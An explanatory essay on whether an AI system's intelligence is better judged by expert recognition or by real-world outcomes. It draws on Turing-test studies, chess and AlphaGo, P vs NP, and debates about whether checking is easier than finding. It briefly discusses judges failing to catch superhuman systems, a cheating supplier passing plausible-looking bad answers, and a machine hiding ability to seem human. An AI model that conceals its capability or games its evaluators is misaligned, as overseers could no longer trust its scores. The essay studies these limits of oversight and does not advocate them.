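# Judging intelligence by expert recognition or by results in the world

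## The two tests and the argument for preferring results

People can test how intelligent a person or a machine is in two ways. They can judge whether its answers are right, or they can act on the answers and watch what happens. The official who times a race needs a stopwatch and a camera but, as Khovanova (2012) points out in *Judging the Tail*, does not need to be a runner. No instrument measures the importance of a theorem, so the committee that awards the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, has to consist of mathematicians. Because its members cannot be experts in every branch of the subject, they rely on letters of recommendation, whose writers, Khovanova adds, want to promote their own field.

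In a *recognition test*, a judge uses existing knowledge to decide whether an answer is correct or good. The judge may be a person, a panel or a computer model. In an *outcome test*, somebody acts on the answer, or waits, and scores it by what happens. Some tests that look mechanical are recognition tests because they rely on verdicts that experts gave in advance. For example, to measure an AI system that diagnoses patients, developers take cases that human experts have already judged and see whether the system does as well. Manheim describes this practice in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. The stored list of expert verdicts is an *answer key*. Waiting a year to see which of the patients fall ill would turn the same cases into an outcome test.

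The word "recognising" covers two questions here. One is whether picking out the right answer shows intelligence, and the other is whether the test writer's approval of the answer measures it. The dispute between the two tests is about the second question. For example, an item from an online IQ test that Khovanova once took showed five designs and asked which was least like the other four. She chose the right triangle because it was the only shape without symmetries, but the answer key had the circle because it was the only shape that was not a polygon. (One of her readers used symmetry to defend the circle, since it has infinitely many symmetries.) Khovanova is sceptical of the test writer's approval in this case, since there is no reason to think that people who write IQ tests are near the top of the range of intelligence, or that their tests can identify the people who are.

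### What the tests are meant to measure

For the purpose of comparing the two tests, intelligence means success at reaching goals across many situations. The idea comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions and, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The width matters to them. In another of their papers, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that they mean coping with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, as opposed to mastering one fixed and known environment. They also put the definition into a formula:

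$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run and whose total reward is bounded, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. No general method exists for computing $K$, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

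The weights are also a choice. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept nearly the same definition of general intelligence but deny that it can be reduced to one number without being arbitrary. Model X might give a system a score of 3.56, they say, but an equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different one. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field. If they are right, it is safer to speak of a system's level at chess or at diagnosis than of its overall level, and "better than the judge" has to mean better at the task in question.

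Some people think intelligence lies in how success is achieved, which a definition based on success alone leaves out. Laufer (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Humans*, imagines a pupil who answers every two-digit multiplication correctly but turns out to have memorised all 10,000 answers. An outcome test would give the pupil full marks. Laufer, who writes about schooling, would have the pupil explain why the method works. A related view defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares this definition with five others before settling on a seventh, the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

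Someone who holds Legg and Hutter's view can answer Laufer by asking the pupil for three-digit products, because a pupil who has only memorised answers fails as soon as the range of questions widens. This deals with crude memorising, but the two views still differ over whether the amount of computation matters. Of two agents that reach the same goals equally often, one may have used far more computation, and Legg and Hutter refuse to count it as less intelligent for that. They call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". Anyone who agrees with them has already gone some way towards accepting outcome tests. The remaining question is whether experts' approval is a good enough measure of success.

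### Turing's test and Feigenbaum's

The most famous test of machine intelligence is a recognition test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing's interrogator needs no special knowledge, but in 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version with expert judges. As Laufer recounts it, a specialist asks a colleague and a computer deep questions about their field, and the computer passes if the specialist cannot pick out the colleague more often than chance would allow. Feigenbaum acknowledged that the specialist is judging behaviour, not mechanism. Laufer's worry about the memorising pupil therefore applies here too, since it might take a long time to expose somebody trained only to answer as an expert would.

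Machines now pass the ordinary version of the Turing test, at least under some conditions. In Jones and Bergen's (2025) *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, over 1,023 games. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games. In Temtsin's (2025) *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which used the older GPT-4 and set no time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the passes elsewhere. The difference between the models may also explain some of the difference in results.

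Either way, the interrogators were probably not measuring intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that well-prompted models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people. If fallibility helps a machine pass, a machine that is much better than people at something has a better chance of passing if it doesn't show that ability.

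A machine can also pass because the judge misses a difference between its text and a human's. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish this from a pass where there is no difference to find. To tell the two apart, they collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then saw pairs of answers, one human and one machine, and tried to say which was which. They were scored on sensitivity, a measure on which 0 corresponds to guessing.

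When the machine answers came from GPT-4, people scored 1.36 at spotting the machine's answer and 1.10 at spotting the human's. With GPT-5, their scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 as an interrogator. A simple statistical model using only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so people missed much of the difference that was there. The experiment tested whether judges could tell who wrote an answer, so it cannot show that experts misjudge correctness. But it does show that different judges can reach different verdicts on the same texts. It also bears on the judge's own intelligence, because GPT-5 picked well but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

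Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, generalises Turing's test by replacing the human judge with the contestants, who judge one another. Agent B talks, with equal probability, either to another copy of itself or to agent A posing as B, and guesses which. A ranks at least as high as B if B guesses correctly with probability at most $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. A ranks strictly higher if it can also detect B posing as A when the roles are reversed. Mitropolsky argues that this is perhaps the only possible definition of relative intelligence, because an agent can only observe others from outside, and whatever it cannot distinguish by any observation is the same for its purposes.

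The scheme needs no human expert, and it addresses the complaint that judges fall behind, since stronger agents bring stronger judges. One theoretical gap is that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, A should rank at least as high as C. Mitropolsky has so far proved this only for a special class of agents in a modified version of the experiment. A bigger problem for measuring correctness is that A passes by giving the answers B would have given, including B's mistakes. The ranking therefore shows which agents can imitate which others, but not how often any of them is right.

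### The argument

Manheim illustrates the case against expert judges with chess. In 1970, programs such as Mac Hack VI played decently but could not compete with grandmasters. If someone had started tracking their progress then by having grandmasters grade their moves, the grades would have ranked the programs in roughly the right order for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the ones that win. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have meant nothing.

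Chess programs play against each other and are ranked by their wins and losses. Manheim says this is how we know that programs did not become far better than the best humans until around a decade after Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s. A grandmaster could not necessarily have told a slightly better program from a vastly better one just by playing against them.

Generalised, the argument runs as follows:

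1. We want to know how often a system is right, including on tasks where it is better than any human.
2. An expert approves only those answers that the expert can follow.
3. So above that level the expert's approval stops tracking correctness.
4. Results do not depend on whether a judge understands the answer.
5. We can obtain results in sufficient number, soon enough and safely.

Results are therefore the better test, and the only one of the two that works above the experts' level. The *judge's ceiling* is the level at which experts' approval stops tracking correctness. Below this ceiling, experts' grades are good enough, as they would have been for Mac Hack VI.

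Not everybody shares the purpose stated in Premise 1. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that we evaluate systems to predict how they will perform later, outside the test. If a hospital only wants to know whether a system is as good as a competent doctor, competent doctors can probably judge that. The premise matters to people who expect systems to exceed that level.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the support for it at this stage is rather thin. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, offers a similar general rule, that you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own. This may well be true, but it is his own observation rather than the result of a study. The premise is also too strong as stated. If experts approved only what they could follow, their only errors above the ceiling would be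 rejections of right answers. Manheim gives an example of this kind of error. A system finds a cancer on a scan in which no human can see one, the patient is marked healthy in the answer key, and the system's score goes down because it was better than the people who wrote the key.

Real experts presumably also approve some answers they cannot follow, perhaps because the answers are fluent or come from somebody they trust. That would make premise 2 false, but it would hardly make the experts' judgment more reliable, because they would then approve some wrong answers as well as reject some right ones. Step 3 requires only that, above some level, experts lack good grounds for their verdicts.

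The main counter-claim is that that level lies well above the experts' own, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Khovanova thinks this is why the Fields committee more or less works. Its members only have to understand the mathematics they reward, which is easier than creating it. Similarly, the grandmaster who would never have found a winning move might still see its point once it was on the board. How much easier checking is depends heavily on the kind of question and on whether the answer comes with something that helps the checker, such as a proof. But even if the counter-claim is right, there is still a limit to what experts can recognize. Khovanova herself allows that a genius could be so far ahead of everyone else that the committee would fail to appreciate the new idea.

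Premise 4 is plainly true of the stopwatch, but outcome tests can still have a ceiling. Self-driving cars, Manheim says, already get into fewer accidents than human drivers, and we can count the accidents without understanding how the cars drive. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so we can't tell from the count whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. More generally, Burden points out that two systems that both score 99% may differ considerably in ability if the test does not discriminate among high performers. An outcome test with this problem needs a harder task, whereas a recognition test needs a better judge. Harder tasks are often easier to find than better judges, but not always. For example, nobody is going to test the cars on the road at twice the speed limit.

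Manheim is most doubtful about premise 5. In principle, the case of the patient with the invisible cancer provides a result, since the disease may be visible to a human a year later, but somebody would have to go back and compare, and he thinks that unlikely. The problem is worse for treatment. When a system recommends a medicine that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they do not prescribe it, and nobody learns what it would have done. The experts' approval therefore decides whether there will be any result to observe. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the argument, because it arises exactly where the system is supposed to be better than its judges. It is also why Manheim concludes that in many fields superhuman ability may arrive without anyone being able to tell.

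### Where current AI tests fall

A test of an AI system may run automatically and still depend on somebody's opinion. It helps to ask of any test what would have to go wrong for a correct answer to get a bad mark.

| Kind of test | How it works | How a correct answer could fail | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | Specialists read two answers and choose the better one | The specialists do not see that it is correct | Recognition |
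| Answer key | A program compares the answer with one that experts accepted earlier | The experts were wrong, or accepted only one of several good answers | Recognition, carried out in advance |
| Test suite | A computer runs the code that the system wrote and checks what the code does | The checks demand something that the task did not | Outcome, on cases that people chose |
| Proof checker | Software verifies every step of a proof in a formal language | The system has a sound proof but cannot put it into that language | Closer to outcome: no judge has to follow the proof |
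| Forecast | The system gives a probability for an event, and the evaluators wait | An unlikely event happens | Outcome |

Test suites and proof checkers do not fit either definition neatly. A test suite runs the code and checks what happens, so the result does not depend on whether anyone understands the code. But people wrote the checks, and code that passes them may still fail in use. A proof checker does not test anything in the world outside mathematics. It is still closer to the outcome tests, because its result is as reliable for a thousand-page proof as for a short one, whether or not any mathematician could follow the argument. However, a mathematician must still read the formal statement at the top and recognise it as the theorem people wanted.

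## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

The best defence of recognition tests is that a judge may be able to check an answer they could never have found. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The obvious method is to divide 8051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly to give 97. Anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

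The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Checking the right answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and Cook adds that the security of the internet depends on this. Trying one prime after another would take more than $10^{995}$ divisions, and although faster methods exist, they are still far too slow.

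A *certificate* is extra material that makes an answer quick to check. For example, if someone claims that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90 and adds that the factor is 83, the judge can confirm the claim with one division instead of searching for a factor. Certificates greatly weaken premise 2, that experts approve only what they can follow. The judge has to follow only the check, which may be easy even when the answer came from something far cleverer than the judge.

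### What P ≠ NP would establish

Computer scientists have made this idea exact. They count a method as fast if the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check with a fast method. In symbols, let $L$ be the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. Then $L$ is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

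$$x\in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w|\le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1.$$

Here $w$ is the certificate, and $|x|$ and $|w|$ are the lengths of the input and certificate. In the example, $x$ consists of the numbers 8051 and 90, $w$ is 83, and $V$ checks that 83 is in the range and divides 8051. The definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers. If the question is whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 80, the answer is no, and the definition doesn't guarantee a short way to show that.

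Every question in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer directly. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP cannot be answered quickly. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson informally asks whether solving a maths problem yourself is harder than checking somebody else's solution. He notes the irony that P versus NP is itself a very hard problem whose solution we could still recognise.

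Kun (2017), in *NP-hard does not mean hard*, explains how researchers identify the problems that represent the difficulty of a class. A problem is hard for the class if every problem in the class can be turned into it with a limited amount of work, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Aaronson describes complete problems as re-encodings of one another, so a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all the others. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that no NP-complete problem has a fast general method.

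P ≠ NP is still a much weaker claim than "checking is easier than finding". The conjecture concerns the worst inputs as they get longer, so a solver might deal quickly with most of the inputs that people care about, which is why Kun's title is a sensible warning. For example, 8051 is easy to factor for someone who notices that it is 8100 − 49, or $90^2-7^2$, which equals $(90-7)(90+7)$. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself show that factoring is hard. Nor would it show how checking compares with finding outside NP, where there may be no short certificate to check.

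A weaker guarantee does not depend on the conjecture. For a yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding one, because a judge who can answer the question can ignore the supplied answer and work it out independently. This is enough for a hospital whose doctors are as good as the system they are testing, but it doesn't help judges who could not have answered the question themselves, and the argument is about those judges.

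### Which tasks are easy to check

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that evaluating is easier than producing in many areas outside mathematics. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of smartphones, since having a preference about them is easier than building one. He allows some exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, since anyone can verify one but it is very hard to produce one without the secret key. They do the same job as handwritten signatures, but cryptographers designed them to be easy to check.

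The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, sorts tasks by how the two costs compare. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Building Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, he says, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some things take longer to check than to produce, such as the factual claims in an essay. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, and it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. (The diet needs an outcome test. An expert in nutrition might have an informed opinion of it, but the opinion wouldn't settle the matter.)

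Some ordinary office work also falls in the middle group. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, gives translation as an example, because to be sure that a translated paragraph is right you more or less have to translate it yourself. Another of Yang's examples is pulling one number out of a particular table in each of a million PDF files. No single file is difficult, but the only way to check its number is to open the file, find the table and read off the number, which repeats the whole task. So checking can take as much work as doing, even when both are easy.

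Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Anyone with an answer key can quickly mark a competition maths problem, and enough test cases can show whether a program works without anyone reading it line by line. Test cases are more useful than answer keys for judging systems that are better than people. Someone must solve a problem to write its answer key, so a key can't be used for problems that nobody has solved. To write test cases, a person needs to know what the program should do but not how to make it do it, so test cases work even for programs that no human could have written.

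Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well, so developers need a way to score them. Wei lists five conditions that make this work:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
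3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check is closely correlated with the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked, as opposed to just passed or failed.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and thinks that solvable problems meeting all five conditions will be solved within a few years. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and tries to improve on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei says that this problem meets all five conditions, which is true if the task is to rank arrangements. A computer can check that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one, and so confirm that an arrangement beats the previous record. But this check doesn't show whether an even smaller hexagon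 is possible.

The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved, but he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly use benchmarks that are easy to score, nearly every benchmark that AI systems solve will be easy to score, whether or not the law is true. He also gives no units for the two quantities he calls proportional. The reasoning about training is more convincing, since a developer who cannot score answers has nothing to train on.

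If the law is even roughly right, it somewhat supports the case for recognition. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Systems would then tend to overtake people first at tasks where people, or programs that people wrote, can check the answers. This support doesn't extend to the many tasks that are hard to verify.

### Wentworth's objection

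Sudoku and factoring are favourite examples because their answers are so easy to check. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks that such cases mislead people about how easy checking is elsewhere. He says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, arise because Christiano thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy. This is Wentworth's reading of Christiano, and at least one commenter said it was not accurate at all.

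Wentworth thinks P ≠ NP is probably true, and puts the chance that P = NP at about 10–15%. But he argues that the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from thinking about NP, which is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The conjecture is then only that checking is easier than finding *among problems that are easy to check*, which is much less impressive.

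He also gives an example in which checking an answer is harder than finding one. It is trivial to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running for ever, because the program can just print one word and stop. But Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply to this uses the example of a pile of sand. If you ask somebody for a pile more than six inches tall and they make one of twelve inches, you can see at once that it is tall enough. If they make one of 6.0000001 inches, checking it takes very precise instruments and probably a discussion of what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that is impossible to assess, you can ask for one that more obviously halts.

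This is quite a good reply for delegating work, because a customer who can insist on clear cases never has to judge the unclear ones. It is less good for measuring ability. A judge who sends back every answer that isn't obviously right will send back some right answers, and the most able system may have the most answers that are right but not obvious. Its score would then fall for the same reason as in Manheim's example of the invisible cancer. Asking for a clearer answer solves the problem only if the system can supply one, for example by adding a certificate.

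The reply also assumes that the supplier is not trying to cheat. Someone who wants to get a bad answer past the judge will look for one that seems clearly right, so the judge will have no reason to send it back. For example, it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole. But if an honest assistant points out the hole, the judge can usually confirm it easily, if necessary by using it to break in. A judge with a good assistant can therefore catch flaws that neither the judge nor the judge's colleagues would have found.

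The trouble is that this works for the claim that there is a hole and not for the claim that there is none. It is the same difference that the definition of NP makes between "yes" and "no". The location of a hole is a short certificate. There is usually no short certificate for the absence of holes, and a judge who fixes them one after another never reaches a point at which somebody can show that the last one has gone. Peer review has a similar limit. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. (When one participant in the discussion suggested that hardly anyone would review papers if missing a mistake meant a death sentence, the answer was that hardly anyone would write them on those terms either.)

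In Wentworth's own example, a contractor sends back a big chunk of code, and the customer has to verify that it does what they want and has no security holes. Some tools are supposed to verify this, but the customer must first express what they want in a formal language, which Wentworth says is at least as much work as writing the code. Wei's layperson quickly sees that the website works, but this is a different check, because a layperson can see that photos load and comments appear but not whether the passwords are safe.

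AI systems may make code easier to write but harder to check. The software researcher Martin Monperrus says that AI-written code looks plausible, which makes it harder to review than code that is obviously wrong, and that there is far too much of it for human reviewers to keep up with.

Wentworth's refrigerator raises a different problem. He wants to buy the one that is best for him by his own long-term values. He says that this problem is not in NP, because he has no idea how to write a test that the best refrigerator, and no other, would pass. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, since he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones. A commenter objected that this has nothing to do with computing power, because choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until somebody says what counts as best. If Wentworth could write a scoring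 rule that was quick to apply, he could just score every model in the shop. The commenter seems to be right, but the recognition test still fails here because the judge has no standard to apply.

A more damaging objection is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it without being easy. A refrigerator may have flaws that nobody noticed when buying it, but one commenter on Wentworth's post argued that this matters only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Noticing them is easier. People who could never make a chair, for example, can tell whether they can sit on one. Wentworth responds that the properties we can easily check usually don't include all the ones we care about. He has often got a sore neck at a desk and realised only later that the screen's position was the cause. He adds that most properties don't need to be hard to verify for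 his argument to hold, because one is enough if we can't do without it.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Wentworth could refute the claim that checking is easier than finding only with tasks that take more work to check than to do, and the refrigerator is not obviously one. But the reliability of a judge's verdicts depends on whether the judge can do the checking, not on whether checking is easier than finding. Even if building a safe operating system is ten times as hard as checking one, the check may still be too hard for anyone.

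The defence that checking is easier than finding holds only when a certificate exists and somebody can write down the standard the answer has to meet. Factoring meets both conditions. The refrigerator has no written standard. "This program has no security holes" can be given a fairly precise standard, but there is usually no short certificate. When both conditions hold, the judge may be able to check answers from a system far more capable than the judge; otherwise, the judge has to rely on expertise.

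### Does picking out the right answer show intelligence?

The arguments so far concern the judge as a measuring instrument, but judging is also an ability. Many tests of people and machines measure it by asking the candidate to pick the right answer from a list. If recognising an answer is easier than producing one, perhaps it should count for less. The essay *Generating vs Recognizing* holds that it is "both easier and less valuable". In one of its examples, a student follows a proof in a textbook, agrees with every step and feels that the subject makes sense. The student then covers up the steps, tries to do the proof alone and finds that the agreement meant little. The essay offers examples like this rather than an experiment, but anyone who has revised for a maths exam will probably recognise the feeling.

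The two abilities are arguably closer than this. Somebody who can reliably recognise the right answer can also produce it, given enough time, by checking every possible answer until one passes. The recogniser lacks a good way of searching. A reader of the essay said that without one, each second added to the time needed to recognise an answer may double the time needed to find it by trial and error, from one hour to two and then to four. If an answer consists of 100 choices between two options, there are $2^{100}$ possible answers, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The reader made the same point about fiction and music, where people with excellent taste find they can't write anything by trial and error.

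The credit a recogniser deserves depends on how we define intelligence. Legg and Hutter choose not to penalise an agent for using more computation, so in principle a perfect recogniser with unlimited time would be as intelligent, on questions of this kind, as someone who saw the answer immediately. When time is limited, however, most of the intelligence lies in finding the answer.

Tests that ask candidates to choose also give credit for luck. With $k$ options, someone who knows nothing will be right on average $1/k$ of the time. If a candidate knows a proportion $p$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is $s=p+(1-p)/k$, and therefore

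$$p=\frac{s-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Suppose that a system writes the correct answer to 40% of a set of questions, and picks the correct answer 55% of the time when it has four options to choose from. It looks better at recognising than at producing. But with $s=0.55$ and $k=4$ the formula gives $p=0.30/0.75=0.40$, so guessing could explain the whole difference. The correction is only approximate. Candidates who can rule out two silly options will do better than blind guessers without knowing any answers, which means that the score depends on how good the wrong options are. (On the odd-one-out question with five designs, a blind guesser would have agreed with the test writer one time in five, and Khovanova did not.)

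Tests that ask whether a given answer is correct have a related problem. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves everything will be right 90% of the time without showing any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The test therefore needs separate approval rates for right and wrong answers, which for this judge would both be 100%.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI models understand the kinds of language and images they can produce. The models could do better than people at producing outputs, but consistently did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as choosing the right output from several or answering questions about it. The researchers argued that people nearly always understand expert work before they can produce it. The models had learned directly from expert work and could apparently imitate it without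 that understanding. Because the study compared models with people, it does not show that any model was worse at recognising than at producing on a common scale.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 problems that are easy for a computer program to check. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, a solution is $8/(3-8/3)$, which is hard to find but takes seconds to confirm. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, its performance fell substantially. When a reliable program checked the answers, performance rose, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4 was told only to try again. So a system can be unable to check its own answers reliably even when the check is easy for a program. Results from complexity theory apply to a checker that follows the checking procedure correctly, which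 GPT-4 did not do.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer models sometimes do better than people. GPT-5 beat the human participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but only at recognising who had written an answer.

Developers often have a second model check the first to compensate for the first model's weakness at checking. Yang argues that this is circular for tasks like translation, because if checking is almost as hard as solving, it is unclear why anyone should trust the checker more than the solver. Monperrus, however, thinks that AI reviewing is the only stable arrangement for AI-written code. Who is right depends largely on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time,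 so when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or nearly 99%. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, the same as either model alone. We can't tell from their agreement which case we are in without testing them on questions whose answers we know from another source.

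## Whether experts can recognise answers better than their own

In *Charmides*, Plato considers a judge who has no certificate to check and no expertise to rely on. Critias defends the idea that wisdom is a knowledge of knowledge, so that a wise man can tell what he and other people know and don't know. Socrates asks how someone with this knowledge and no other would tell a real physician from a pretender.

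Plato has Socrates argue that a wise man might notice that a physician has knowledge of some kind, but would have to be a physician himself to tell whether it is knowledge of medicine. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, which is health and disease. To test whether somebody knows medicine, the wise man has to judge whether what that person says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, and only someone who knows medicine can do that. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Socrates concludes that the wise man, like any other artist, "will only know his fellow in art".

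This argument is convincing about what the physician says but weaker about what he does, because a patient who knows no medicine can still tell that the fever has gone. It also gives less support than it seems to for premise 2, that experts approve only what they can follow. Socrates treats medicine as something that people either have or lack, and he doesn't discuss an ordinary physician judging a brilliant one. On his account both know medicine, so perhaps the ordinary one can judge the other.

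The grandmasters in Manheim's chess example also practise the art they are judging. Their grades would have ranked the programs of 1970 well, because those programs were so weak that a move a grandmaster would have rejected was nearly always a mistake. As the programs improved, they made fewer mistakes while the grandmasters made about as many as before. A growing share of the disagreements would then have been the grandmasters' fault, but the grades would still have counted every one against the program.

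Manheim points out that when a chess program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, we now defer to the program because programs win. In a field with no such contest, people have no comparable reason to defer, and they keep treating each disagreement as the machine's error.

### Move 37

The chess grading example is imagined, but something similar happened in Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the three-time European champion Fan Hui in all five official games, though he won two of five quick unofficial ones. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, looked through the games, decided that the program played like a top amateur and predicted that he would crush it. He lost to it four games to one in March 2016.

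Lee's mistake is less clear than the score suggests, because DeepMind had five more months to train the program after its games against Fan Hui. He was right that it had weaknesses. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes errors in those games, and solid, conservative moves that today's much stronger programs rate as inefficient. So Lee may have judged the games fairly well but predicted the match badly. Other experts made different predictions. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had an equal chance.

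The best-known disagreement between AlphaGo and the experts came in the second game, when AlphaGo played move 37. One commentator called it very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that the commentators were almost unanimous that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

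AlphaGo's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The move would have been wrong by an answer key made of strong players' choices. But the estimate describes what people would play, not what they would approve of once they saw it. Fan Hui, who was advising the AlphaGo team, was puzzled by the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the black stones already on the board. So before anybody knew the result, at least one expert recognised a good move that experts would almost never have found.

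Move 37 is mixed evidence for premise 2. It shows that experts' first reactions to a strong move can be wrong, but Fan Hui's case suggests that some experts can follow such a move when they have time to study it.

It was also only one move, in a game that lasts about 150 moves on average, and AlphaGo might have won without it. People remember it because it was surprising and successful, but most moves that no expert would play are presumably bad. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was exactly as unlikely, and it helped him to win. Whether a move surprises experts is therefore a poor guide to whether the move, or the player who makes it, is good.

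### Marking by agreement

Whether experts' grades become meaningless above the experts' own level, or only less precise, is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose that a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. The judge marks a system by comparing its answers with the judge's own, and counts an answer as correct if they agree. The system is right with probability $s$. The two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there are only two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the system's expected score is

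$$0.8s+0.2(1-s)=0.2+0.6s.$$

A perfect system scores 80%. A system exactly as good as the judge scores 68%, and one that flips a coin scores 50%.

Each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.6 of a point to the score, but the better of two systems still has the higher expected score, even when both are better than the judge. If we know how often the judge is right, we can also work out a system's accuracy from its score. A system that scores 74% must be right 90% of the time, since $0.2+0.6\times0.9=0.74$. Premise 3, that approval stops tracking correctness above the expert's level, is therefore false when errors are independent.

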